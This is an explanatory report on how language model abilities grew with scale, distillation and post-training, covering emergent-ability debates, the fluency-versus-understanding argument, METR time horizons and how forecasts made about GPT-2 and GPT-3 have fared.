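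Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) measured the effect on models of three sizes, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters.

| Student's parameters | Perplexity with ordinary training | Perplexity with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

With distillation, a model of 400 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinarily trained model two and a half times its size.

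However, someone has to train the teacher first. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, 2025) accounts for the compute this takes. If a teacher already exists, or will train several students, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. If a developer has to train a new teacher for a single student, ordinary training is usually the better use of the compute. A small model's parameter count can therefore be a misleading guide to the compute used to make it, because much of that compute may have gone into training a larger model.

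Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 without distillation and tried to remove all AI-generated text from the training data. The company believes that models acquire abilities faster by imitation, but are then harder to steer and to keep improving.

### Performance per parameter

Better data, longer training and distillation have reduced the model size needed for a given test score. According to a Scientific American article on Stanford University's annual AI Index, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had 540 billion parameters in 2022, while a model with 3.8 billion could do it by 2024. That would be a 142-fold reduction.

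The starting point is wrong, though, because Hoffmann and colleagues reported 67.5 percent for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, in March 2022. Measured from there, the necessary size fell 18-fold in about two years, halving roughly every six months instead of every three and a half months.

*Densing Law of LLMs*, a study by Chinese researchers first released in 2024, finds a rate close to the faster one, using a more careful method. The researchers trained a family of small reference models and used it to estimate how test results depend on size. They could then calculate how large a reference model would have to be to perform as well as any other model. A model's "density" is that calculated size divided by its actual size, so a model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. The highest density among open models doubled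 about every three and a half months.

This record covers the best model at each date rather than a typical one, and only on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Developers know these tests and may choose training data that resembles them, so density may rise faster than usefulness. No comparable measurement exists for coherence over long texts.

The evidence on prose points in the same direction but is less precise. Text by models of about 7 billion parameters seems to have become harder for readers to recognise as machine-written since 2020. Size still mattered for long outputs in 2025, even within the Qwen2.5 family, which had benefited from recent training methods.

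The same improvements carry over to larger models, so a falling minimum size doesn't mean size has stopped helping. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a consumer graphics card take less than a year to reach the level of the leading models, but by then the leading models have improved further.

### A small model that readers preferred

Post-training can matter more to readers than a hundredfold increase in size. GPT-3 was a base model, so it often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests.

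In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) turned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters into a series called InstructGPT. They used the two usual steps of post-training. For the first, about 40 contractors wrote example responses. For the second, reinforcement learning, the contractors ranked different responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings and so score new responses. A penalty limited how much this second step changed the models.

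When contractors compared responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, they preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Post-training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The smaller model had mainly learned what kind of text people wanted, so the result doesn't mean that it had become the better writer. A comparison of the two 175-billion-parameter models shows this. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good responses. Part of GPT-3's disadvantage was evidently that nothing in the original prompt indicated that an answer should come next.

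The prompts also favoured InstructGPT, since most came from customers who were already using an early version of it and wrote their requests to suit it. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences, so the models had not just learned their own trainers' tastes. Size still mattered among models with the same post-training, as the contractors preferred the larger InstructGPT models to the smallest one.

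In tasks such as summarising a given document, InstructGPT added information that was not in the document 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. That is a gain in coherence, but the experiment didn't test whether a 1.3-billion-parameter model could keep a long story consistent.

### Predictable stories

Training a model to give the answers people prefer may make its fiction worse. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) compared 28 models with professional authors, using short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 2010 and 2019 and a second collection from writing workshops. At each point in a story, a model received the text so far and wrote a continuation exactly as long as the author's next sentence. Sui then measured the same model's loss on both the continuation and the author's sentence.

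In one example, the author's next sentence introduces a plot twist, while the model's continuation is a stock quotation. On average, the authors' sentences were two to four times as surprising to the models as the models' own. The table shows this ratio for *The New Yorker*, before and after post-training. A ratio of 1 would mean both were equally predictable.

| Model | Base model | After post-training | Change |
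|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | +38% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | +13% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | +8% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | +50% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | +39% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | +76% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | +53% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | +55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.17 | 2.13 | −2% |
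| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 2.12 | 2.07 | −2% |

Among the base models, size made almost no difference. Post-training usually widened the gap between the two scores, but by less in the larger models of each family than in the smallest. Post-training hardly affected the Llama and Mistral models, so it doesn't inevitably widen the gap. Sui suggests that Gemma 3 did worst because Google trained it by distillation, which can make a student model's choices narrower than its teacher's. Changing the sampling method didn't help much. For the post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the gap only from 1.81 to 1.67.

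The ratio can stay steady even when a larger model predicts text better. Between the OLMo 2 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the average score for the authors' sentences fell from about 2.4 to 2.2, which means the larger model predicted them better. But its own sentences also became more predictable, by nearly the same proportion, so the ratio barely changed.

The method also exaggerates the gap, because a model scores its own choices as unsurprising. Sui checked this by having a separate model, the post-trained Llama 3.1, score the writing of four others. The authors' sentences were still more surprising, but the ratio fell from 2–4 to 1.02–1.16. All four models were post-trained, so for base models the finding that size hardly matters rests on their scores for their own text.

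Another of the study's measures, which held up better under the separate scorer, compares the probability of each token given the whole story with its probability given only its own sentence. For *The New Yorker*, the earlier part of the story made the authors' words about 3.7 times as likely on average, and the models' words between 5.6 and 6.9 times as likely, so the models' sentences followed more closely from what had come before. On this measure, size did help the base models a little, narrowing the gap between them and the authors by 8 to 14 percent from the smallest to the largest model in each family.

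GPT-2 had nearly the opposite problem. Its predictions improved with a correction that favoured words made more likely by the longer context. The post-trained models of 2026 seem to favour such words too much for good fiction. Their stories are coherent, in that each sentence fits the story so far, but predictable.

It is less certain that unpredictability makes fiction better. Sui found that more surprising passages received higher marks for quality, but the correlations were only about 0.1, and the marks came from a program trained on experts' preferences, not from readers. Measures of surprise also can't distinguish invention from error. A sentence in which Marta's drowned brother came down to breakfast would count as highly surprising whether the author had planned a ghost story or forgotten that the brother was dead.

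## Did other abilities grow along with the quality of the text?

Larger models also became better at tasks other than writing, but later and less evenly. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, readers told the 13-billion-parameter model's news articles from human-written ones with 55 percent accuracy, close to guessing, but that model got only 8 percent of three-digit additions right. The 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent right, although its articles were only slightly harder to identify.

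### Why predicting text could teach other skills

Many web pages contain examples of people performing tasks in writing. Interviews contain questions and answers, and many articles end with a summary. Radford and colleagues found translations in GPT-2's English training text, such as a remark that the word "perfume" is better in French, where it is "parfum". Predicting "parfum" there requires a little knowledge of French.

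"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, puts the argument in terms of probabilities. A system built for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input. A general system must also account for the task, so it estimates p(output | input, task). A single text can contain the task, the input and the output, such as the words "translate to French" followed by an English sentence and its French version. Ordinary training covers every token of that text, including the French ones. A model with the lowest possible loss on all text would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the outputs, even though nobody had labelled them.

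We can't tell from this argument how soon a real model will learn any particular task. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10 percent to almost 100 percent. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023. A model could therefore learn to add without any visible effect on its scaling curve. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would pick up tasks in this way, and they tested GPT-2 on several without further training.

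### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension. Radford and colleagues gave it a document, a conversation about the document and a new question. Its answers scored 55 out of 100 on F1, compared with 89 for people. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. But it often seemed to rely on simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

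GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly without a document, while systems that could look up the answer got 30 to 50 percent. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest, which did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Since the two had the same training text, this is good evidence that size helps a model store facts. GPT-2 was also right more often when it gave its answer a high probability, getting 63 percent correct on the 1 percent of questions where it was most confident.

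GPT-2's summaries of news articles scored 21.40 for overlap with human-written summaries, barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, which scored 20.98. The article's first three sentences scored 31.55. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", after the article. Without it, the score fell to 15.03, so the model had evidently learned what kind of text follows those letters. Its output read like a summary but confused details such as how many cars had crashed.

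### GPT-3's results by size

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 mainly with few-shot tests, in which the prompt contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and the model's parameters don't change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on trivia questions (TriviaQA), word analogies from an old American college entrance exam, and addition.

| Parameters | Trivia | Analogies | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
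|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 30.5 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 40.4 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 42.8 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 48.4 | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 51.9 | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 8.40 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 65.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

Knowledge of trivia improved with each increase in model size. Addition hardly improved over a 54-fold increase in size, but then accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12 to 56 percent when the model doubled in size. Three-digit addition improved sharply between the last two rows, but the model also grew 13-fold between them, so the improvement may have been more gradual than the table suggests.

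The largest model did more than recall sums it had read. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers also included mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggest that it was calculating incorrectly rather than misremembering.

Larger models also made better use of examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 had often supplied a word that could not end the sentence. Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 several passages with a blank at the end, each followed by the missing word. This raised the largest model's accuracy from 76 to 86 percent but lowered the smallest model's from 43 to 22 percent, apparently because the smallest model could not infer the pattern in the examples.

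The largest GPT-3 beat the previous record on LAMBADA by 8 points without examples in its prompt and by 18 with them. These gains were evidence against an argument Bisk and colleagues had made the same year. They had pointed out that doubling the size of a recent model added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and argued that much larger hardware and datasets were not the way forward.

On other tasks, performance did not improve with size at all, at least across the range of GPT-3 models. In Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 scored 49 percent, and guessing gives 50. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's left-to-right design was the cause.

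### Why some gains look sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's addition. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it, so extending the earlier part of the line would not have predicted the rise. The Word in Context test fit this pattern. Google's PaLM, which processes text from left to right as GPT-3 does, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters, so that design had not caused GPT-3's failure.

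The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while two larger models, GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion), did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and design changes might explain the difference. They also noted that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look sudden.

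Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) expanded that remark into a full explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

| Each token right | All ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
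|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The first column rises steadily, but the second stays close to zero until the model is right on about 80 percent of tokens and then rises sharply. A test with 100 questions would make the change look even more abrupt, because a model in either of the first two rows would probably get none of them right. The third column falls smoothly, so a score that counts wrong tokens would have shown the progress from the beginning. The same formula explains why long texts lose coherence when every token carries a small risk of error.

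Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models got some answers right. They also found that two scoring rules accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported cases came. One rule requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

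For multiple-choice tasks, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" replaced the rule that gives credit only when the model rates the correct option most likely. It used the Brier score instead, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. A model that raises the probability of the correct option from 10 to 25 percent improves its Brier score, even if another option is still more likely. With this score, the jumps in LaMDA's results disappeared.

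However, the scoring method does not seem to fully explain the sudden improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic. If every two-digit sum had a three-digit answer and errors in each digit were independent, accuracy per digit would have risen from 27 to 49 percent between the 125-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models, and then to 82 percent at 13 billion. This rise is smoother than in the original scores but still steepens sharply after 6.7 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen this because the 13-billion-parameter model was not among the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered outside users.

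*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes the explanation more directly. Du and colleagues tested versions of their models saved at different stages of training on two collections of exam questions, one of them MMLU. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. The last two scores are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the turning point. One possible cause is that the models had to learn how multiple-choice questions work before they could show what they knew.

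The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some tasks, including one on the periodic table, still show jumps when scored in other ways. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for emergence, which divides the total change in score by the median change from one model size to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total change is 85 points and the median change is 10. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last increase a jump.

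Chance may also partly explain sudden gains in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes repeatedly training models to add numbers, changing only the random starting values of their parameters. The results fell into two groups, models that learned the task and models that did not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token of the answer. If larger models are merely more likely to learn the task, improvement can look sudden when only one model is trained at each size. GPT-3's results come from one run per size, so its sharp improvement between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters could be partly luck.

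*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the use of examples in the prompt. This makes the gains easier to understand, but they still depend on size, since larger GPT-3 models were much better at using examples.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness with which new abilities appear as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many apparent leaps hide steady progress, which matters for forecasting, but they explicitly did not rule out emergent abilities. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to the person who asked for it, so an ability can become useful quite suddenly even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

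### Fluency and understanding

A different objection is that a model could keep getting more fluent without understanding anything. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text has no way to learn what speakers intend, because its training data contains only the language.

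In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the two. It handles small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking, mentions having some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

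Bender and Koller claim that the octopus doesn't understand the messages even while it answers them well. No test score can settle this, because it follows from their definition of meaning. They also predict that such a system will fail when it has to deal with something new. To support this prediction, they gave GPT-2 the bear question and some simple sums, which it handled badly.

Later results count heavily against the prediction. The largest GPT-3 was also trained only on text, and it got all 2,000 of OpenAI's two-digit additions right. A language model also has far more to learn from than the octopus did, since its training text includes advice about bears and descriptions of what people do with sticks. It may learn enough about the structure of the world from that text to answer sensibly, even without contact with the things described.

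Patel and Pavlick tried to measure such structure by describing a small grid in text and asking models to relate words such as compass directions to positions in it. Wei and colleagues report that only the largest GPT-3 did better than chance. This suggests that a model trained on text can learn how directions relate to one another and apply that to a new layout. But the grid was itself made of text, so the result doesn't show that the model connected "north" with anything outside language, a connection that Bender and Koller's definition requires.

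Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning if its training combined text with other information about the world. Many leading models now also learn from images and from reinforcement learning on problems where a program checks the answer. Their abilities show that the octopus example is a poor guide to current systems, but they don't show that predicting text would have been enough on its own.

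In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues draw a more practical distinction, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, awareness of what other people think, and keeping track of a situation. In humans the two depend on different parts of the brain, and some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. The researchers concluded that language models had largely mastered formal competence but that their functional competence remained patchy.

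This fits the history of GPT-3, whose 13-billion-parameter version wrote convincing news but could not add. It also helps explain why some kinds of coherence arrive later than others. Fluency is mostly a matter of formal competence. Global coherence also needs functional competence, because a writer has to remember that Marta's brother has drowned and know that he therefore can't come to breakfast. The boundary between the two competences is not sharp, however. A model has to follow the situation in a LAMBADA passage to predict the missing word, and models learned to do this from next-token prediction alone.

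Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that more text prediction might not produce functional competence, which would often need specialised training or separate components. Some of the progress since 2024 has come in this way, through further training for reasoning and access to tools such as calculators and search engines.

### Predicting test scores from scale

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but developers usually want to know what the model will be able to do. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and extended them to models with ten times the compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. At that error, a model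 forecast to score 50 percent on a task could easily score 32 or 68.

A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on one task, because different abilities appear at different sizes. If scores on one task jump at 10 billion parameters and scores on another jump at 50 billion, their average climbs more steadily than either. Researchers can therefore have a good idea of how much better the next model will be overall without knowing which new abilities it will have.

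*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a better way to predict performance on individual tasks. It uses test results from about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. A few underlying measures of ability accounted for most of the differences among the models, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against these measures, and results from weaker models could be used to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks. This supports the view that sudden gains are often predictable in hindsight or with enough data. But the method predicts some test scores from others, so it needs results from models that already show the beginnings of the ability.

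### From two seconds to seventeen hours

Most tests soon become too easy for new models, so it is hard to compare GPT-2 with the models of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gets around this by recording how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

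METR's trend begins with GPT-2, which had a time horizon of about 2 seconds. By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, according to a summary by the visualisation group Globaia. That is about 30,000 times as long, or about 15 doublings in just over seven years, an average of one every six months. The summary adds that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

The horizon does not measure how long a model spends working, and a model that succeeds half the time is well short of reliable. The starting estimate is also rough, because GPT-2 could attempt only the shortest tasks and METR counted the rest as failures. If that estimate were off by a factor of two, the total of 15 doublings would change by only one.

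A single uncorrected mistake can spoil a long task, just as it can spoil a long text, so much of the increase could have come from models making fewer mistakes or getting better at noticing and repairing them. METR plots horizons against release dates, not model size, and the trend combines the effects of larger models, more data, better post-training and better software for running the models as agents. It shows that abilities other than writing grew enormously after GPT-2, but not how much of that growth came from size.

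### Post-training as a second source of progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests to score models on a common scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the record-setting models with built-in reasoning and those without. The line for reasoning models, which begins with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, rises by 14 points a year. The other line, which runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

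The faster line has been accurate so far. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and when extended to mid-September it reaches 165.8. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month, at 166. The index doesn't show differences between skills, such as Astra leading on mathematics tests but not on software engineering.

The difference between 14 and 6 partly reflects when the models were released. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so other changes after early 2025, such as in spending on data or hardware, also contribute to the difference. Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's data show the effect of reasoning more clearly. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, and Alibaba released versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning on the same day. The Llama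 3.1 models show the effect of size.

| Models compared | Main difference | Index scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion and 405 billion | 51 times as many parameters | 115.4 and 129.0 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 133.1 and 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | Reasoning | 139.0 and 144.8 | 5.7 |

Training a model to reason, without making it larger, raised its score by about as much as the best non-reasoning models gained in a year. Increasing the number of parameters 51-fold raised the score by roughly twice as much, although a point may not represent the same improvement at both ends of the scale, and each score is uncertain by a few points. Size clearly still helped, but by 2025 it was no longer the only way to make a model much more capable.

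It is harder to say which part of the new method was responsible, because several parts arrived together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that within a few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation for each answer. Reasoning may not account for the whole acceleration. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend in time horizons.

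The acceleration also may not extend to writing. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, which cover mostly mathematics and programming. It did not find it in the fourth, an index based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, though the data for the period before reasoning models covered only about a year. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can with a sum or a piece of code. Checking a novel for contradictions is much less reliable, since two AI judges can differ widely in how many they find. Post-training has therefore weakened the link between the quality of a model's prose and its other abilities, so a developer can now make a model much better at mathematics without making its stories any more coherent.

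## What did people predict from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what happened?

Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers and writers published forecasts based on GPT-2 and GPT-3, many of which have since proved right or wrong. Some were about larger models trained only to predict text, while others were about any later AI system. The difference matters because the leading systems of 2026 have also had extensive post-training, and many use tools such as search engines and proof checkers.

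### What OpenAI expected in 2019

In February 2019, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that scores rose log-linearly with size across four GPT-2 models, meaning each doubling of the parameters added roughly the same number of points. OpenAI expected more compute and data to raise the scores further. Translation is a good test of this because GPT-2 was poor at it. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A year later, GPT-3 scored 39.2 with examples in its prompt. GPT-3 was also trained on far more French, since OpenAI had filtered most non-English text out of GPT-2's training data, so the gain doesn't come from size alone.

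OpenAI also predicted writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation learned without paired sentences, and better speech recognition. All of these now exist, though they were not always developed in the way OpenAI expected. For example, OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper (2022), on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio.

OpenAI also expected harmful uses, such as fake news and spam, so it released GPT-2 in stages. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had found people discussing misuse online but no significant steps towards it. They expected someone eventually to offer a public service for producing text in bulk, and called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. OpenAI opened such a service in June 2020.

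The predicted flood of propaganda has been less evident. Collier (2026) observes in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that AI has affected the information environment much less than many people expected in 2021. Some of the trouble has instead come from chatbots' answers to sincere questions. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14 percent of questions about how to vote in the US midterm elections.

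Solaiman and colleagues also named four trends to watch.

| Trend | Evidence in November 2019 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on personal devices | The company Hugging Face had the smallest GPT-2 running on iPhones | Capable models run on home computers, but the leading ones need data centres |
| More controllable text | Experimental models accepted a headline or a code for the style | Post-trained models follow ordinary instructions |
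| More analysis of risks | Nobody knew how to compare two models' potential for misuse | California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks |
| Easier tools | Websites continued whatever a visitor typed | More than a billion people use AI |

All four were right, but they were fairly safe, since each extended something already under way and none came with a number or a date. Solaiman and colleagues made a more daring remark about the third trend, doubting that developers could remove all potential for misuse without giving up some of the flexibility that makes a model useful. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot described such a trade after removing material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5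 to 81 percent, which left it still very capable of hacking.

### Alexander's thought experiment

The blogger Scott Alexander thought GPT-2 mattered for more than its prose. His Slate Star Codex post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) describes the brain as largely a machine for making predictions. For example, someone who hears "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" fills in the missing word before thinking about it.

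A machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 only blended up the internet and returned the result. Alexander replied that people do the same thing but blend more finely (SSC Podcast, 2019). He imagined a series of increasingly skilled plagiarists. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the second swaps some words, and the third rearranges the sentence. The best understands the idea well enough to put it in any words he likes, which nobody calls plagiarism.

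GPT-2 had picked up skills nobody had taught it, such as counting from one to five, matching a phrase to its acronym and writing verse. *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* argues that reasoning might arise in the same way. In its thought experiment, a text predictor has almost unlimited computing power and has read an almost unlimited number of proofs. The simplest way for it to predict the next step of any proof would be to have an internal model of mathematics. Someone could then type in "P ≠ NP", the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, and the program would predict a proof one step at a time.

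P versus NP is still open, but AI has solved other problems of comparable fame. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s.

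Alexander was right that a descendant of GPT-2 could do original mathematics, but the proofs don't confirm his account of how it would happen. His imaginary program learned only by predicting text, whereas Claude has had post-training, and Alpöge guided its approach for much of the work. Alexander's argument also assumed near-infinite resources, so it couldn't be used to predict when anything would happen, and it would have been hard to refute if progress had stopped in 2020.

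### Marcus and the trophies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, drew a very different conclusion about GPT-2 in his 2020 article for The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He credited the model with writing fluent sentences, keeping to a topic and its characters, and coping well with typing errors, but he also listed its failures. It gave a total of five when a text put two trophies on a table and added another, and 24 when there was one cookie on each of four plates. It wrote that a person from Athens spoke fluent Greek, but that one from Hamburg spoke English and one from Mykonos spoke Creole. Told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it just repeated that A is bigger than B. It got 20.6 percent right on a pilot set of questions that Marcus had introduced in December 2019.

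Some of these failures were partly due to the format. GPT-2 was a base model, and Marcus gave it unfinished passages to continue. In one, everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives in Springfield. GPT-2 added that Peter hadn't known until that night that Susan was a ghost, which is a poor inference but a reasonable start to a story. The format explains the 24 cookies on four plates less well, because that number wouldn't make sense in a story either.

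Marcus saw GPT-2 as a test of the idea, associated with John Locke, that intelligence comes from experience and needs little built-in knowledge. The model had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, space or time. It was trained on an enormous amount of text and still couldn't keep track of who did what to whom. Marcus concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

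He repeated the exercise after GPT-3 came out. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had GPT-3 continue a story in which a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

The specific failures have fared differently since then:

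- Simple sums went first. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's own test, within months of Marcus's article about trophies.
- Short chains of logic are no longer a problem in mathematics, since a model that can write a machine-checked proof can cope with A, B and C.
- Marcus warned against taking medical advice from GPT-2. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that its diagnostic system solved 83 percent of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials.
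- Keeping track of events is only partly solved. Models manage it over a few pages, but Wan and Chen's AI judge still found many contradictions in machine-written novels.
- Answers still vary with small changes in the set-up, though far less wildly than GPT-2's did.

Marcus also argued more broadly that predicting is not the same as understanding. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would in effect understand. Marcus replied that people understand plenty of sentences they could never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, yet they understood the line. This is a good argument that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction, but it doesn't address Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would require understanding. Like the octopus argument, the dispute depends partly on what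 "understanding" means, and better test scores can't settle it.

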